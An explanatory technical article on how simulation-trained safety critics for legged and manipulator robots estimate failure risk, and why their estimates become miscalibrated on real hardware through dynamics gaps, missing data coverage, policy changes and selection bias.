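# Miscalibration of simulation-trained safety critics on real robots

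## What is a safety critic, and how does a robot use one?

A safety critic is a learned function, usually a neural network, that estimates how likely a robot is to fail if it takes a given action in its current situation. It runs alongside the controller that does the robot's ordinary job. If the estimate gets too high, a filter blocks the action or a backup controller takes over. A critic learns from failures, which can damage a real robot, so engineers often train it in simulation. Its estimates may then be wrong on the real robot. If the critic estimates a 2% chance of a fall in situations where the real robot falls one time in five, the robot will carry on when the filter or backup controller should intervene.

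The word "critic" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. There, a critic (called a reward critic here) is a network that estimates how much future reward an action will bring. A safety critic estimates future failure in much the same way. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) described a version called SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), which later methods have adopted.

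### A robot that may fall

*SAC-Loco* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) presents a controller for a four-legged robot that walks at a commanded speed while people push and pull it. This setup illustrates the standard terms.

The *state* is the robot's situation at one control step. The robot has access to only part of it: which way gravity points relative to its body, how fast the body is rotating, the angles and speeds of its twelve joints, its previous action and the current command. It has no sensor for the force of a push, for example. The *action* is a set of twelve target joint angles, which a simple low-level controller turns into motor torques. The *policy*, written π, is the rule that picks an action in each state, here a neural network. The *transition dynamics*, written P, give the probability of each possible next state after the robot acts. On the real robot, these probabilities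 depend on physical properties such as the weight of the body, the grip of the feet and the lag of the motors, which a simulator can only approximate.

The critic also needs a *failure signal* c, which is 1 if the robot has failed and 0 otherwise. Zhang and colleagues count the robot's base touching the ground or the robot falling over as a failure. A signal this crude is practical because anyone can see that a robot has fallen, as Srinivasan and colleagues point out, whereas it is very hard to list in advance every combination of posture and movement that leads to a fall. The critic learns those combinations from the failures that have been recorded.

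The robot should do its task well while rarely falling. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, write this as a constrained decision problem:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma_r^t\, r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q^\pi(s_0,a_0) \le \varepsilon$$

Here r is the task reward, for instance for keeping to the commanded speed, γ_r makes later rewards count for less, and Q is the discounted chance of failure from the starting state. ε is the *risk threshold*, the most risk the designer will accept. This constraint limits an average, so a policy that falls in one run out of twenty can still meet a 5% limit. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this kind of constraint with methods that aim for safety at all times. Some roboticists reject any budget for falls. The stated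 aim in *SafeExplorer* (2026) is to make falls as rare as possible, because a fall can break the hardware, damage property or injure a bystander.

### The safety Bellman equation

The quantity the critic has to learn is the expected sum of future failure signals, each discounted by how far off it lies:

$$Q^\pi(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, c_{t+k} \;\Big|\; s_t, a_t\Big]$$

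The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and is separate from the discount on rewards. Nobody can sample an unlimited future, but the sum has a recursive structure. Take out its first term, and what remains is the same sum started one step later and multiplied by γ, so that Q at this step equals c plus γ times the expected Q at the next step. One correction is necessary. The episode ends when the robot falls, so after a failure there is no next step to add, and a factor of (1 − c) removes it:

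$$Q^\pi(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q^\pi(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big]$$

The safety Bellman equation sets Q = 1 for a fallen robot. For a robot that is still standing, Q is the discounted average of the critic's values over the states and actions that may come next. Suppose the discount factor γ is 1, and a long stride on a wet floor has a 10% chance of ending in a skid, where the critic's value is 0.6, and a 90% chance of ending in a normal step, where it is 0.02. The stride's value is then 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.078, so a risk threshold of 0.05 would rule it out.

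A network learns Q from recorded transitions, each containing a state, an action, the failure signal and the next state. These are stored in a *replay buffer*, the collection of past experience used to train a critic or policy. For each transition, the training program computes a target from the right-hand side of the equation, using a slowly updated copy of the network to estimate the next-step value. It then adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the network's output and the target. Most targets are therefore estimates. Only transitions that end in a fall have targets based on an observed failure, and training spreads that information to earlier states one step at a time.

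The expectation in the equation depends on both the dynamics and the policy. Srinivasan and colleagues specify the dynamics as those of the *pretraining* environment, so even a perfect critic trained in a simulator would estimate only how often the simulated robot fails. The policy matters because a cautious step looks dangerous if a clumsy controller takes the steps after it. Early in training, the buffer fills with clumsy behaviour, and a critic trained on all of it would overestimate the risk of failure. Srinivasan and colleagues avoid this by training the critic on recent runs of a policy that the critic already constrains.

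### When is Q a probability?

If γ = 1 and every episode ends at the first failure, the failure signal equals 1 at most once per episode. The sum inside the expectation is then 1 if the robot fails and 0 if it doesn't, so its average is exactly the probability that the robot ever fails. Both conditions are necessary. Without termination, a robot that lay on the ground for fifty steps would be counted as failing fifty times, and Q could be far above 1.

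With γ below 1, a fall after k steps counts as only γ^k. Q is then the average of γ^T, where T is the number of steps until failure, so it can never exceed the true probability of failing and can be far below it. Thananjeyan and colleagues set γ between 0.5 and 0.85 depending on the task, and used γ = 0.55 with a risk threshold of 0.05 for their main experiment on a physical robot. With those settings, a failure that is *certain* to happen in five steps has a Q of 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.050, just over the threshold, while one that is certain in six steps has a Q of about 0.028 and passes as safe. The threshold therefore works as a short-range alarm and does not limit the chance of failure to 5%.

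*Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) also interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues for another step. Under this reading, the episode ends at random with probability 1 − γ after each step, and Q is the chance that the robot falls before that happens. The number of steps until this random ending follows a geometric distribution, as *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) explains. Its mean is 1/(1 − γ), which is about two steps for γ = 0.55 and a hundred for γ = 0.99. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same two readings, time-to-event and random horizon, for the opposite quantity, the discounted chance of *reaching* safety.

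One reason not to set γ to 1 is that a robot with any fixed chance of falling per step will eventually fall if it walks forever. Without a time limit, Q would therefore be 1 everywhere and could not distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones. Thananjeyan and colleagues describe a milder form of this problem. Raising γ lets the critic register danger earlier, but if γ is too high, the estimated risk spreads across all states and actions until safe and unsafe ones look alike. Designers therefore choose the γ that makes the critic most useful, and Q no longer has a plain meaning as the probability of failure. *EigenSafe* (2025) criticises learned safety critics because they typically learn surrogate values with no inherent tie to the actual probability of staying safe over a given period.

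### Three uses of the critic

*Rejecting actions.* SQRL uses the critic to filter the policy's actions before they reach the motors. At each step the policy proposes several candidate actions, SQRL discards those with Q above ε, and the robot takes one of the rest, sampled in proportion to its probability under the policy. If every candidate exceeds ε, the robot takes the one with the lowest Q. A walking robot then tends to brace itself and make no further progress on the task. During pretraining, SQRL chooses actions just below the threshold because they give the most information about where the boundary lies. The critic and policy then move to a new task, where the critic vetoes actions while the policy continues to learn. A newer variant, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026), corrects the proposed action with a closed-form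 projection.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that SQRL keeps the discounted failure probability under the threshold ε, given four assumptions. The critic must be exact for every state and action it has experienced. The pretraining data must cover everything the robot meets afterwards. Every safe state must have a safe action. Finally, any action that can lead immediately to failure must do so with probability greater than ε. A change of environment between training and use directly threatens the first two assumptions. Srinivasan and colleagues did not impose these assumptions in their experiments, which transferred between simulated tasks and used no hardware. They also tuned ε and γ during pretraining, because tuning them on the target task would be unsafe. A robot that inherits a critic this way therefore also inherits the values of ε and γ chosen in pretraining.

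*Switching to a recovery policy.* Here a high Q hands control to a second controller, the *recovery policy*, whose only purpose is to return the robot to safety. Recovery RL works this way, and so do several legged robots. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the recovery policy returns control to the learner once it predicts no further violations. Zhang and colleagues trigger the switch with a critic that sees only the state and estimates the chance that the recovery policy could still save the robot, so a *low* output triggers it. Thananjeyan and colleagues note that a critic that also takes the action as input can stop a bad action before the robot takes it, whereas a state-only critic can't intervene until the robot is already in a bad state.

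The critic can also penalise the policy for risk during training, usually through a Lagrange multiplier λ. The policy maximises reward minus λ·(Q − ε), where Q is the critic's risk estimate and ε is the threshold. A second update raises λ when Q exceeds ε and lowers it when Q is below ε. SQRL uses this penalty as well as its veto. Other methods subtract λQ from the reward at every step, or shrink λ to zero on a schedule. A penalty alone provides no safeguard at run time, when the robot does whatever its policy has learned.

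A critic that underestimates risk causes a different problem in each role. As a veto, it lets dangerous actions through. As a switch, it activates the recovery policy too late or not at all. As a penalty, it penalizes dangerous actions too little, so the policy may learn to prefer them.

### Recovery RL, step by step

Recovery RL shows how the parts fit together over the life of a robot.

Recovery RL starts with offline data, a set of recorded transitions that must include failures but need not show the task going well. For the walking robot, this would mean recordings of stumbles and falls. Thananjeyan and colleagues worked mostly with simulated navigation and manipulation, where they collected violations by steering towards the nearest obstacle or by adding noise to the controls near fragile arrangements of blocks. They also used a physical robot, the da Vinci Research Kit surgical arm,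 and gathered 6,000 transitions on it, of which 649 contained violations. Because this data came from the arm itself, the hardware experiment does not test a critic transferred from simulation, though the algorithm would accept simulated data just as well.

Pretraining then fits the critic to the offline data using the safety Bellman equation and trains the recovery policy alongside it. In the simpler version, the recovery policy is a network trained to choose actions that minimize Q. In the other, a planner uses a learned dynamics model to look several steps ahead, with the critic as its cost function. Both versions rely on the critic to choose actions, so an error in the critic can affect both the decision to switch to the recovery policy and the actions that policy takes.

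The critic and threshold then divide all pairs of state and action into two sets:

$$\mathcal{T}_{\text{safe}} = \{(s,a) : Q(s,a) \le \varepsilon\}, \qquad \mathcal{T}_{\text{rec}} = \text{all other pairs}$$

At every step, the task policy proposes an action. If the state-action pair is in the safe set, the robot executes that action. If the pair is in the recovery set, the robot executes an action from the recovery policy instead. For example, if the walking robot's task policy proposes a long stride on a slippery patch and Q is too high for the pair to be in the safe set, the recovery policy might make the robot crouch.

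This complicates the task policy's training. The task policy proposed a stride, but the robot crouched, and the reward that followed resulted from the crouch. If the task policy learned from the crouch and its reward, it would learn nothing about the consequences of its own proposal and might keep proposing the stride. Thananjeyan and colleagues solve this by *relabelling*. In the task policy's buffer, they store the proposed action with what actually happened next, so the policy learns that proposing a long stride here leads to a crouch and little progress. The critic and the recovery policy have to learn true physical consequences, so they use a separate buffer containing the action the robot actually took. Relabelling suits learning methods that reuse old data. For methods that learn only from the current policy's own runs, *SafeExplorer* develops a different correction for the bias that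 recovery interventions introduce.

All three networks keep learning as the robot operates, so new real data can revise the critic's estimates. The critic learns from the combined behaviour of the task and recovery policies, because together they move the robot.

### Critics that predict a margin

Another family of critics predicts the worst moment to come instead of the chance of failure. They come from reachability analysis, a branch of control theory concerned with which states a system can be kept out of. The designer supplies a safety signal ℓ that varies continuously, negative when the robot is safe and positive when it is not. For a humanoid's balance, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, build it from the height of the body and its tilt. The critic's target is the largest value that ℓ will ever reach from the present state onwards, which satisfies a Bellman equation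 with a maximum where the sum used to be:

$$V(s_t) = \max\{\ell(s_t),\; V(s_{t+1})\}$$

The sign of V indicates whether the robot will ever violate the constraint. Its size indicates how large the violation will be or, if there is none, how much room is left. A robot that will wobble badly and then recover has a V just below zero.

As it stands, this equation is no good for learning, because it has too many solutions. Set V to any constant larger than every possible ℓ and both sides agree. The technical statement is that the equation is not a contraction: applying it repeatedly need not bring two different guesses closer together. The standard repair mixes in the present signal,

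$$V(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s_t) + \gamma \max\{\ell(s_t),\; V(s_{t+1})\}$$

which shrinks the difference between any two guesses by at least a factor of γ per round and leaves a single solution. That solution approaches the original quantity as γ goes to 1. Chen and colleagues instead take the maximum over a randomly chosen number of recorded steps before falling back on the network's own estimate, so that news of a distant fall arrives sooner.

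Several other safety critics are closely related. Hsu and colleagues treat the *reach-avoid* problem, in which the robot must get to a target without failing on the way. *Agile But Safe* (2024) uses a reach-avoid value to decide when a fast-running legged robot should switch to its recovery policy. Rao and colleagues assume an adversary that picks the worst possible disturbance at each step. Sign conventions differ between papers, and positive means safe in some of them. All these critics output a margin rather than a probability, so one can check whether the sign is right and the margin is accurate, but there is no predicted probability to compare with an observed frequency.

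### Why simulation comes first

A critic needs many varied falls to learn what leads to one. Srinivasan and colleagues list several ways to collect them safely: under human supervision, at slow speed, from records of past accidents, or in simulation. Simulation is attractive for legged robots partly because it can restart a fall midway at the same angle and speed, which no laboratory can do with a physical robot. Zhang and colleagues run 4,096 simulated robots in parallel and shove each one at random moments. Whenever a robot fails, they save the 150 time steps before the failure. Later they restart the simulator from those saved moments, let the recovery policy try to rescue the robot, and label each moment by whether the rescue succeeded.

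The drawback of training in simulation is the *simulation-to-reality gap*, the difference between simulated and real dynamics, sensing and starting conditions. Engineers try to narrow this gap by randomising the simulator's physics and adding noise to its sensors, as Zhang and colleagues do. They can then use the trained network on the real robot unchanged (*zero-shot transfer*) or continue training it on data from the real robot (*fine-tuning*).

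### Calibration and false-safe errors

A critic is *calibrated* if its predictions match observed frequencies: of the cases it rates at 5%, about 5% end in failure. (For a discounted critic the frequency has to be the matching one, failures before the random bell, or the comparison is unfair from the start.) *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) treats this as a training objective in its own right, on the grounds that a risk score is useful for a safety decision only if its value means something. A common measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts n predictions into bins, takes the gap in each bin between the average predicted risk and the observed share of failures, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

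$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\,\text{observed failure rate}_b - \text{mean predicted risk}_b\,\big|$$

The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the 0-or-1 outcome, often appears beside it.

Calibration requires more than ranking actions correctly by risk. A critic that estimates every risk at half its true value still ranks actions correctly, so it would be good enough for choosing the safest of several. But a robot that uses this critic with a fixed threshold of 5% will accept actions with a true risk of up to 10%.

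The most important mistake for safety is the *false-safe error*, in which the critic rates a case below the risk threshold although its true risk is above it. A critic can be well calibrated on average and still make this error. Suppose it rates a thousand steps at 4% risk, but half of them carry no risk and the other half carry 8%. About forty of the thousand will end in a fall, so the critic is perfectly calibrated on these cases, yet with a threshold of 5%, half of its ratings are false-safe. The opposite error, rating a harmless action as dangerous, hinders the robot's progress but doesn't damage hardware, so some designers train a *conservative critic*, which is deliberately biased towards overestimating risk.

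The terminology is loose. Chen and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the share of states that are headed for a violation but that the critic classifies as safe. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) measures a "false-safe rate", which is how often the filter lets the robot's ordinary policy continue and the robot then fails. Each step has a true risk, but we can observe only whether the robot falls, so measuring small risks takes many trials. If a robot falls 5 times in 100 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. When a safety system steps in, the result is a *censored outcome*, because nobody learns whether the robot would have fallen otherwise.

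## Why does a critic trained in simulation misjudge risk on the real robot?

A critic that has learned its simulator perfectly can still misjudge risk on the real robot, because the simulated and real robots fall at different rates. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, model the simulated and real processes as differing only in how each state leads to the next and in which states an episode starts. This treats the simulator as more accurate than it may be, since it ignores differences in sensor readings, but even these two differences can make a critic's risk estimates badly wrong.

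A trained critic also has errors that don't come from the change in dynamics. It is unreliable for states and actions that were rare in the replay buffer. Its estimates also describe the policy that ran during training, and the robot usually runs a different one later. And because the robot's software favours actions with low estimated risk, it tends to pick those whose risk the critic underestimates. This selection only biases estimates downward, whereas changed dynamics can shift them in either direction.

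### Changed dynamics

Take a fixed policy, and let V(s) be the critic's value averaged over the actions the policy takes in state s. V_sim is the exact value under the simulator's dynamics and V_real the exact value under the real ones. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, start their analysis of transfer from a standard identity for the difference:

$$V_{\text{real}}(s_0) - V_{\text{sim}}(s_0) = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_{\text{real}}}V_{\text{sim}}(s') - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_{\text{sim}}}V_{\text{sim}}(s')\Big]$$

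Here d is the distribution of states and actions that the real robot encounters starting from s₀, with those t steps later weighted by (1 − γ)γ^t. The bracket is a one-step error, the difference in average risk between taking one real step and one simulated step, using the simulator's values for both. The bracket is zero once the robot has fallen. The identity comes from replacing the simulated steps with real ones, one at a time from the first, and adding up the changes.

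The bracket also has a ceiling. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) uses the standard argument: replacing one probability distribution with another changes a function's average by at most half the function's range times the L1 distance between the distributions. Half the L1 distance is the *total-variation distance*, TV, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. A safety critic's values run from 0 to 1, so the bracket can't exceed TV, and

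$$|V_{\text{real}}(s_0) - V_{\text{sim}}(s_0)| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d}\big[\mathrm{TV}(P_{\text{real}}, P_{\text{sim}})\big]$$

This is the *simulation lemma*, which *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) credits to Kearns and Singh (2002). Published versions usually have (1 − γ)² in the denominator because their total reward can reach 1/(1 − γ). Here, an episode contains at most one fall, so the critic's value is at most 1 and the denominator has one fewer factor of (1 − γ).

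Suppose the simulated robot has a 0.001 chance of falling at each step, the real robot has a 0.005 chance, and γ = 0.95. If a standing robot is always in the same state, the safety Bellman equation reduces to V = γ(p + (1 − p)V), where p is the chance of falling per step. Its solution is V = γp / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

| | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of falling per step | 0.001 | 0.005 |
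| Exact critic value | 0.019 | 0.087 |
| Chance of falling within 50 steps | 4.9% | 22.2% |

The critic values differ by 0.068. The chance of a fall differs by 0.004 between the two sets of dynamics, so the lemma allows a gap of up to 19 × 0.004 = 0.076 in the critic values. The bound is slightly loose because it assumes that the robot is still standing at every future step and that a standing robot has no risk.

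For large γ the bound can be useless. With γ = 0.99 and a TV of 0.02, it allows an error of 1.98 in a quantity that can't exceed 1. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain that the classical proof adds up the mismatch at each step until it exceeds the total probability available. They instead track how much the two distributions still overlap. Rescaled to a critic between 0 and 1, their bound is γδ / (1 − γ + γδ), where δ is the largest TV at any state. It gives 0.071 for the falling robot and 0.66 for the case with γ = 0.99. They use a two-state example to prove that no bound using only γ and δ can be smaller. For a robot, the example amounts to a simulator in which it never falls and a reality in which it falls with probability δ at each step.

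The sign of the bracket in the identity shows whether the critic underestimates or overestimates risk, which TV does not. If the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one, real steps lead to riskier states, so the bracket is positive and the critic underestimates risk. If the simulator has weaker motors or more violent pushes than the real robot experiences, the critic overestimates risk. The same simulator can be optimistic on wet floors and pessimistic on stairs, so that the errors cancel on average while individual vetoes are still wrong. The direction of the error is also not always obvious from the physical parameter. For example, Srinivasan and colleagues raised the friction of a simulated quadruped's feet by 25% between pretraining and use. More grip prevents slips, but it can also make a dragging foot catch.

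With a risk threshold of 0.1, both critic values in the example pass. Replacing the simulated critic with one that is perfectly accurate for the real robot would therefore change nothing, although the robot falls in more than a fifth of its 50-step walks. The threshold misses this risk because the critic discounts later falls. At γ = 0.95, a fall 50 steps away counts for only 0.077 of a fall now. To limit a steady risk to 10% over 50 steps, a designer would have to set the threshold at about 0.038. At that threshold, the difference between simulated and real dynamics would change the decision. The simulated value of 0.019 would pass but the true value of 0.087 would not, so the simulated critic would make a false-safe error.

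A smaller γ limits how much dynamics error can distort the critic's estimate, because the factor γ/(1 − γ) falls from 19 at γ = 0.95 to 2.3 at γ = 0.7. But it also gives less weight to later failures. Srinivasan and colleagues used γ = 0.7 and a threshold of 0.1 by default. A steady 4.7% chance of falling per step would stay under that threshold, even though it amounts to about a 91% chance of falling within 50 steps.

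**Randomising the physics may not help.** A critic trained across many simulators learns their average value if it can't tell which one it is in. If half the simulators have a per-step risk of 0.001 and half have 0.005, the critic's value is about 0.053. A real robot with a per-step risk of 0.005 has a value of 0.087, so the critic underestimates its risk even though the simulators include its exact dynamics.

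As and colleagues construct a case in which every simulator is close to reality, but the robot still learns to choose an unsafe action. It has two actions to choose from, and the one with the higher reward meets the cost limit in simulation. If we omit a common discount factor, the limit is ½ + ε, where ε measures the simulators' error. The chosen action's real cost is ½ + 2ε, which exceeds the limit, while the other action would have met it. Widening the range of simulators doesn't reliably help. In transfer between two simulators of a race car, they widened the throttle parameter's range from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, and the policy still exceeded its cost limit. They also saw violations on a real race car and a real quadruped. These results all concern the accumulated cost of whole policies, and none directly measures a critic's calibration.

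### Missing coverage

The simulation lemma compares exact values, but a network comes close to them only where it has data, because training reduces its error only on the transitions in the replay buffer. For a state and action far from all of these, the output depends on how the network extrapolates, so an unfamiliar action will not necessarily get a high risk estimate.

*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) reports a coverage problem that arises even without a physics simulator. A robot arm had to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling them. Its critic, which predicts a safety margin, learned inside a *world model*, a network trained on recorded robot data to predict what the cameras will show next. In the usual procedure, a safety policy learns alongside the critic and generates the critic's training data. That policy avoids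 spills, perhaps by never grasping the bag, so the critic learns how far the safety policy can stay from failure but sees almost no examples of lifting or dragging the bag. A filter that uses this critic on the real robot has to judge those actions.

Nakamura and colleagues fixed this by taking half of the training trajectories from a task policy. They compared the two critics on the real arm, using a scripted diagonal lift that always spilled the sweets when unfiltered. With the mixed-data critic, the filter removed the unsafe part of the motion and slid the bag along the table. With the critic trained only on the safety policy's data, the arm moved erratically and spilled in 20% of trials. They plotted only ten runs per method, so the rate is rough. The test ran on hardware, but it didn't involve transfer from a physics simulator. The critic was unreliable because its training data contained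 few of the task policy's actions.

Simulation adds its own gaps to the critic's training data. Starting episodes in different states changes which states the critic learns about, but not the correct value of any state, because the state is one of the critic's inputs. If every simulated episode begins with the robot upright on a flat floor, the buffer may hold nothing like a robot that someone switches on while it is leaning against a wall. Changed dynamics can also cause gaps, since a real robot with slow motors may drift into postures that the simulated one never took. Running the same simulator for longer improves the estimates for states it already produces, but it may never produce those postures.

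A sensor error can look like missing coverage. If a tilt sensor reads two degrees low, the critic estimates the risk for a robot standing straighter than the real one. That estimate may be accurate for the reported posture, which may also be common in the buffer, so a check for unfamiliar inputs would not detect the error.

### A change of policy after pretraining

Q(s,a) is the risk of taking action a in state s and then following a particular policy. If the robot then follows a different policy, the critic's estimate can be wrong even if the dynamics match the simulator's and the training data is unlimited.

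Suppose a robot can step carefully, with no risk of falling, or rush, with a 5% chance of falling at that step. The pretraining policy always steps carefully. With γ = 0.95, an exact critic for that policy gives a single rushed step a value of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, because every later step is safe. This is below the safety filter's threshold of 0.1, so the filter allows the step. Now a new task rewards speed, and the new policy rushes at every step. The filter still allows each step, because the critic's value is still 0.0475, which is correct only if the robot steps carefully afterwards. Under the new policy, the true discounted risk is 0.49, and the chance of falling within 50 steps is 92%.

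The simulation lemma also covers this case, because Lobel and Parr state it for transition probabilities averaged over the policy's actions. It applies whether those probabilities change because the floor is slippery or because the robot has started to run. If a faster gait raises the per-step risk from 0.001 to 0.005 on an unchanged floor, the critic values are the same as in the table above.

A policy change can also make a critic too pessimistic, which is why SQRL trains its critic on runs of the filtered policy. Even so, Srinivasan and colleagues drew the next action in each training target from the *unfiltered* policy, because the critic was so pessimistic early in training that it rejected most safe actions. That choice raises the critic's risk estimates, whereas a new task that rewards speed makes them too low. In their simulated test, a quadruped pretrained to walk at 0.3 m/s had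 to learn to walk at 0.4 m/s. It fell around 5% of the time while learning with the filter, and about three times as often without it. The old critic was evidently still useful for a somewhat faster gait, but the fall rate doesn't show how well calibrated it was.

*Importance weighting* is a standard correction for a changed policy. Tangri and Calliess use it to estimate a new policy's cost from real trajectories recorded under an old one. Each step gets a weight equal to the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action divided by the old policy's, and these weights multiply along the trajectory. The transition probabilities cancel because both policies face the same dynamics, so engineers don't need to know them. Correcting simulated trajectories for changed dynamics would also require the ratio of real to simulated transition probabilities, which engineers don't have. The weights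 can also grow so large that a few trajectories dominate the estimate. If the new policy is 10% more likely to take each recorded action, the product after 50 steps is about 117.

### Selection of underestimated risks

Even if a critic's errors average zero over all actions, it underestimates risk on average for the actions the robot takes, because those actions are selected for their low risk estimates. A filter allows actions with low estimates, a recovery policy searches for them, and a task policy penalised for estimated risk learns to choose them.

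Suppose 100 possible actions all have a true value of 0.15, and the critic's estimates have independent errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest of the 100 errors averages about 2.5 standard deviations below zero, so the lowest estimate is about 0.125 too low. The action that looks safest therefore gets an estimate of about 0.025, though it is as dangerous as the rest. With only 10 actions, the lowest estimate is about 0.077 too low.

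A filter that samples from all the actions under a threshold, as SQRL's does, has a milder version of the problem. With a threshold of 0.1, about 16 of the 100 actions pass, with an average estimate of 0.074, though all of them should have been rejected. In a real network, the errors for similar actions are usually correlated, which reduces the effect. If every estimate were wrong by the same amount, selection wouldn't favor underestimated actions. The figure of 0.125 illustrates the mechanism and doesn't predict how wrong any particular critic will be.

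Selection also biases the critic during training. Some methods compute the target for one step from the lowest estimated cost at the next. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, write the problem as an inequality, where e is an estimation error with mean zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{a'}\{Q(s',a') + e(a')\}\big] \;\le\; \min_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

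The expected minimum of noisy estimates is usually lower than the true minimum, and never higher. The low estimate then becomes part of the target for the previous step, so the bias spreads to earlier states. A critic that never takes an explicit minimum has the same problem if its targets use actions from a policy trained to minimise Q.

Gao and colleagues checked this by comparing critics' estimates with the average discounted cost of 1,000 episodes under the current policy. Critics trained with either of the two methods they examined consistently underestimated cost in several simulated environments. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found severe underestimation in a third method, which reuses old data, on two simulated tasks with 100 episodes per check. Both studies tested critics in the same simulator they were trained in, so a critic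 can be too optimistic before it reaches a real robot. Li and Kooij (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, still name biased cost estimates as a cause of constraint violations in methods that reuse old data.

Reward critics have the opposite bias, because choosing the highest of several noisy reward estimates makes the result too high. Wu and colleagues argue that this does less harm. A reward estimate is useful as long as it ranks actions correctly, whereas training compares a cost estimate with a fixed limit. If the estimate is below the limit when the true cost is above it, the penalty multiplier λ decreases when it should increase, and the policy is penalized too little. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) draws the same contrast for critics trained on a fixed dataset. Conservative critics try to offset the underestimation of cost by raising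 risk estimates.

Choosing the policy that scores best in simulation favours policies that benefit from the simulator's errors as well as the network's. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) call this effect *simulation optimization bias* in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that the best policy's score on a finite sample of randomised simulators is, on average, higher than any policy's true score over the whole range of simulators. The proof concerns task reward and whole policies, and it assumes that reality falls within the same range as the simulators. Under that assumption, using more simulators reduces the bias, but it doesn't remove a flaw they all share, such as feet that never slip sideways.

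Work by As and colleagues describes how a policy may often visit situations where the simulator underestimates risk. Suppose a simulator underestimates risk in half of all situations and overestimates it equally in the rest. A policy that seeks reward while avoiding simulated risk will spend more of its time in the situations that look safer than they are. The critic therefore underestimates risk in the situations the robot usually meets, even though the simulator is unbiased overall.

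### What SQRL's safety theorem requires

The proof behind SQRL's safety guarantee shows exactly where transfer does its damage. Write π̄ for the policy that remains once the filter has removed every action rated above ε. For every such policy used during training on the new task, the theorem states that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\bar\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le \varepsilon$$

Srinivasan and colleagues prove by contradiction that a filtered policy stays within the limit. If it exceeded the limit, it would at some point have to take an action that can lead directly to failure. By assumption, such an action fails with probability greater than ε, so an exact critic would have rated it above ε and the filter would have removed it. The proof also assumes full coverage and a safe action in every safe state.

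The discount leaves a small gap in this proof. A failure at the next step adds only γ times its probability to Q, so Q is certain to exceed the threshold ε only if the failure probability exceeds ε/γ, which is 14.3% with SQRL's default settings (γ = 0.7, ε = 0.1). An action with a 12% chance of immediate failure satisfies the assumption as written, but its Q value can be as low as 0.084, which is low enough for the action to be allowed.

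Even after perfect pretraining, transfer breaks the assumption of an exact critic, because "exact" refers to the pretraining dynamics. The proof uses the same transition function for pretraining and the new task, so it covers a new reward on the same robot and floor. If the floor changes, the critic's value of 0.019 in the falling example is still exact for the pretraining dynamics, but it no longer describes the real robot's risk. The coverage assumption fails when the real robot reaches a posture or tries an action that is missing from the simulated data. Srinivasan and colleagues leave such unfamiliar inputs to future work.

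The assumption about immediate failure would be hard to meet on a real robot even if the critic were not transferred from simulation. A walking robot has a small chance of slipping at almost every step. The falling robot's 0.5% and the rushing robot's 5% are below a threshold of 0.1 (10%), so the theorem covers neither, even though such small risks add up over many steps.

A weaker guarantee still holds. If the critic underestimates the true value by at most η for the policy the robot actually follows, any action that passes a threshold of ε has a true value of at most ε + η. A designer can allow for the error by lowering the threshold to ε − η. In the falling example, Lobel and Parr's bound gives η = 0.071 for the dynamics alone, which would reduce a threshold of 0.1 to 0.029. But that calculation uses the real robot's chance of falling per step, which a simulator can't supply.

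## What happened when simulation-trained safety systems were put on real robots?

Srinivasan and colleagues introduced SQRL and tested it only in simulation, leaving real manipulation tasks to future work. In the simplest test, a simulated walker with noisy steps had to get past two lava pits, either over a narrow bridge between them or by a long detour. With the critic, it fell 1% of the time while learning, whereas a simulated quadruped learning a faster gait fell about 5% of the time. In the hardest test, a simulated five-fingered hand had to turn a cube further than it had in pretraining. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method, but a policy without a critic became better at turning it.

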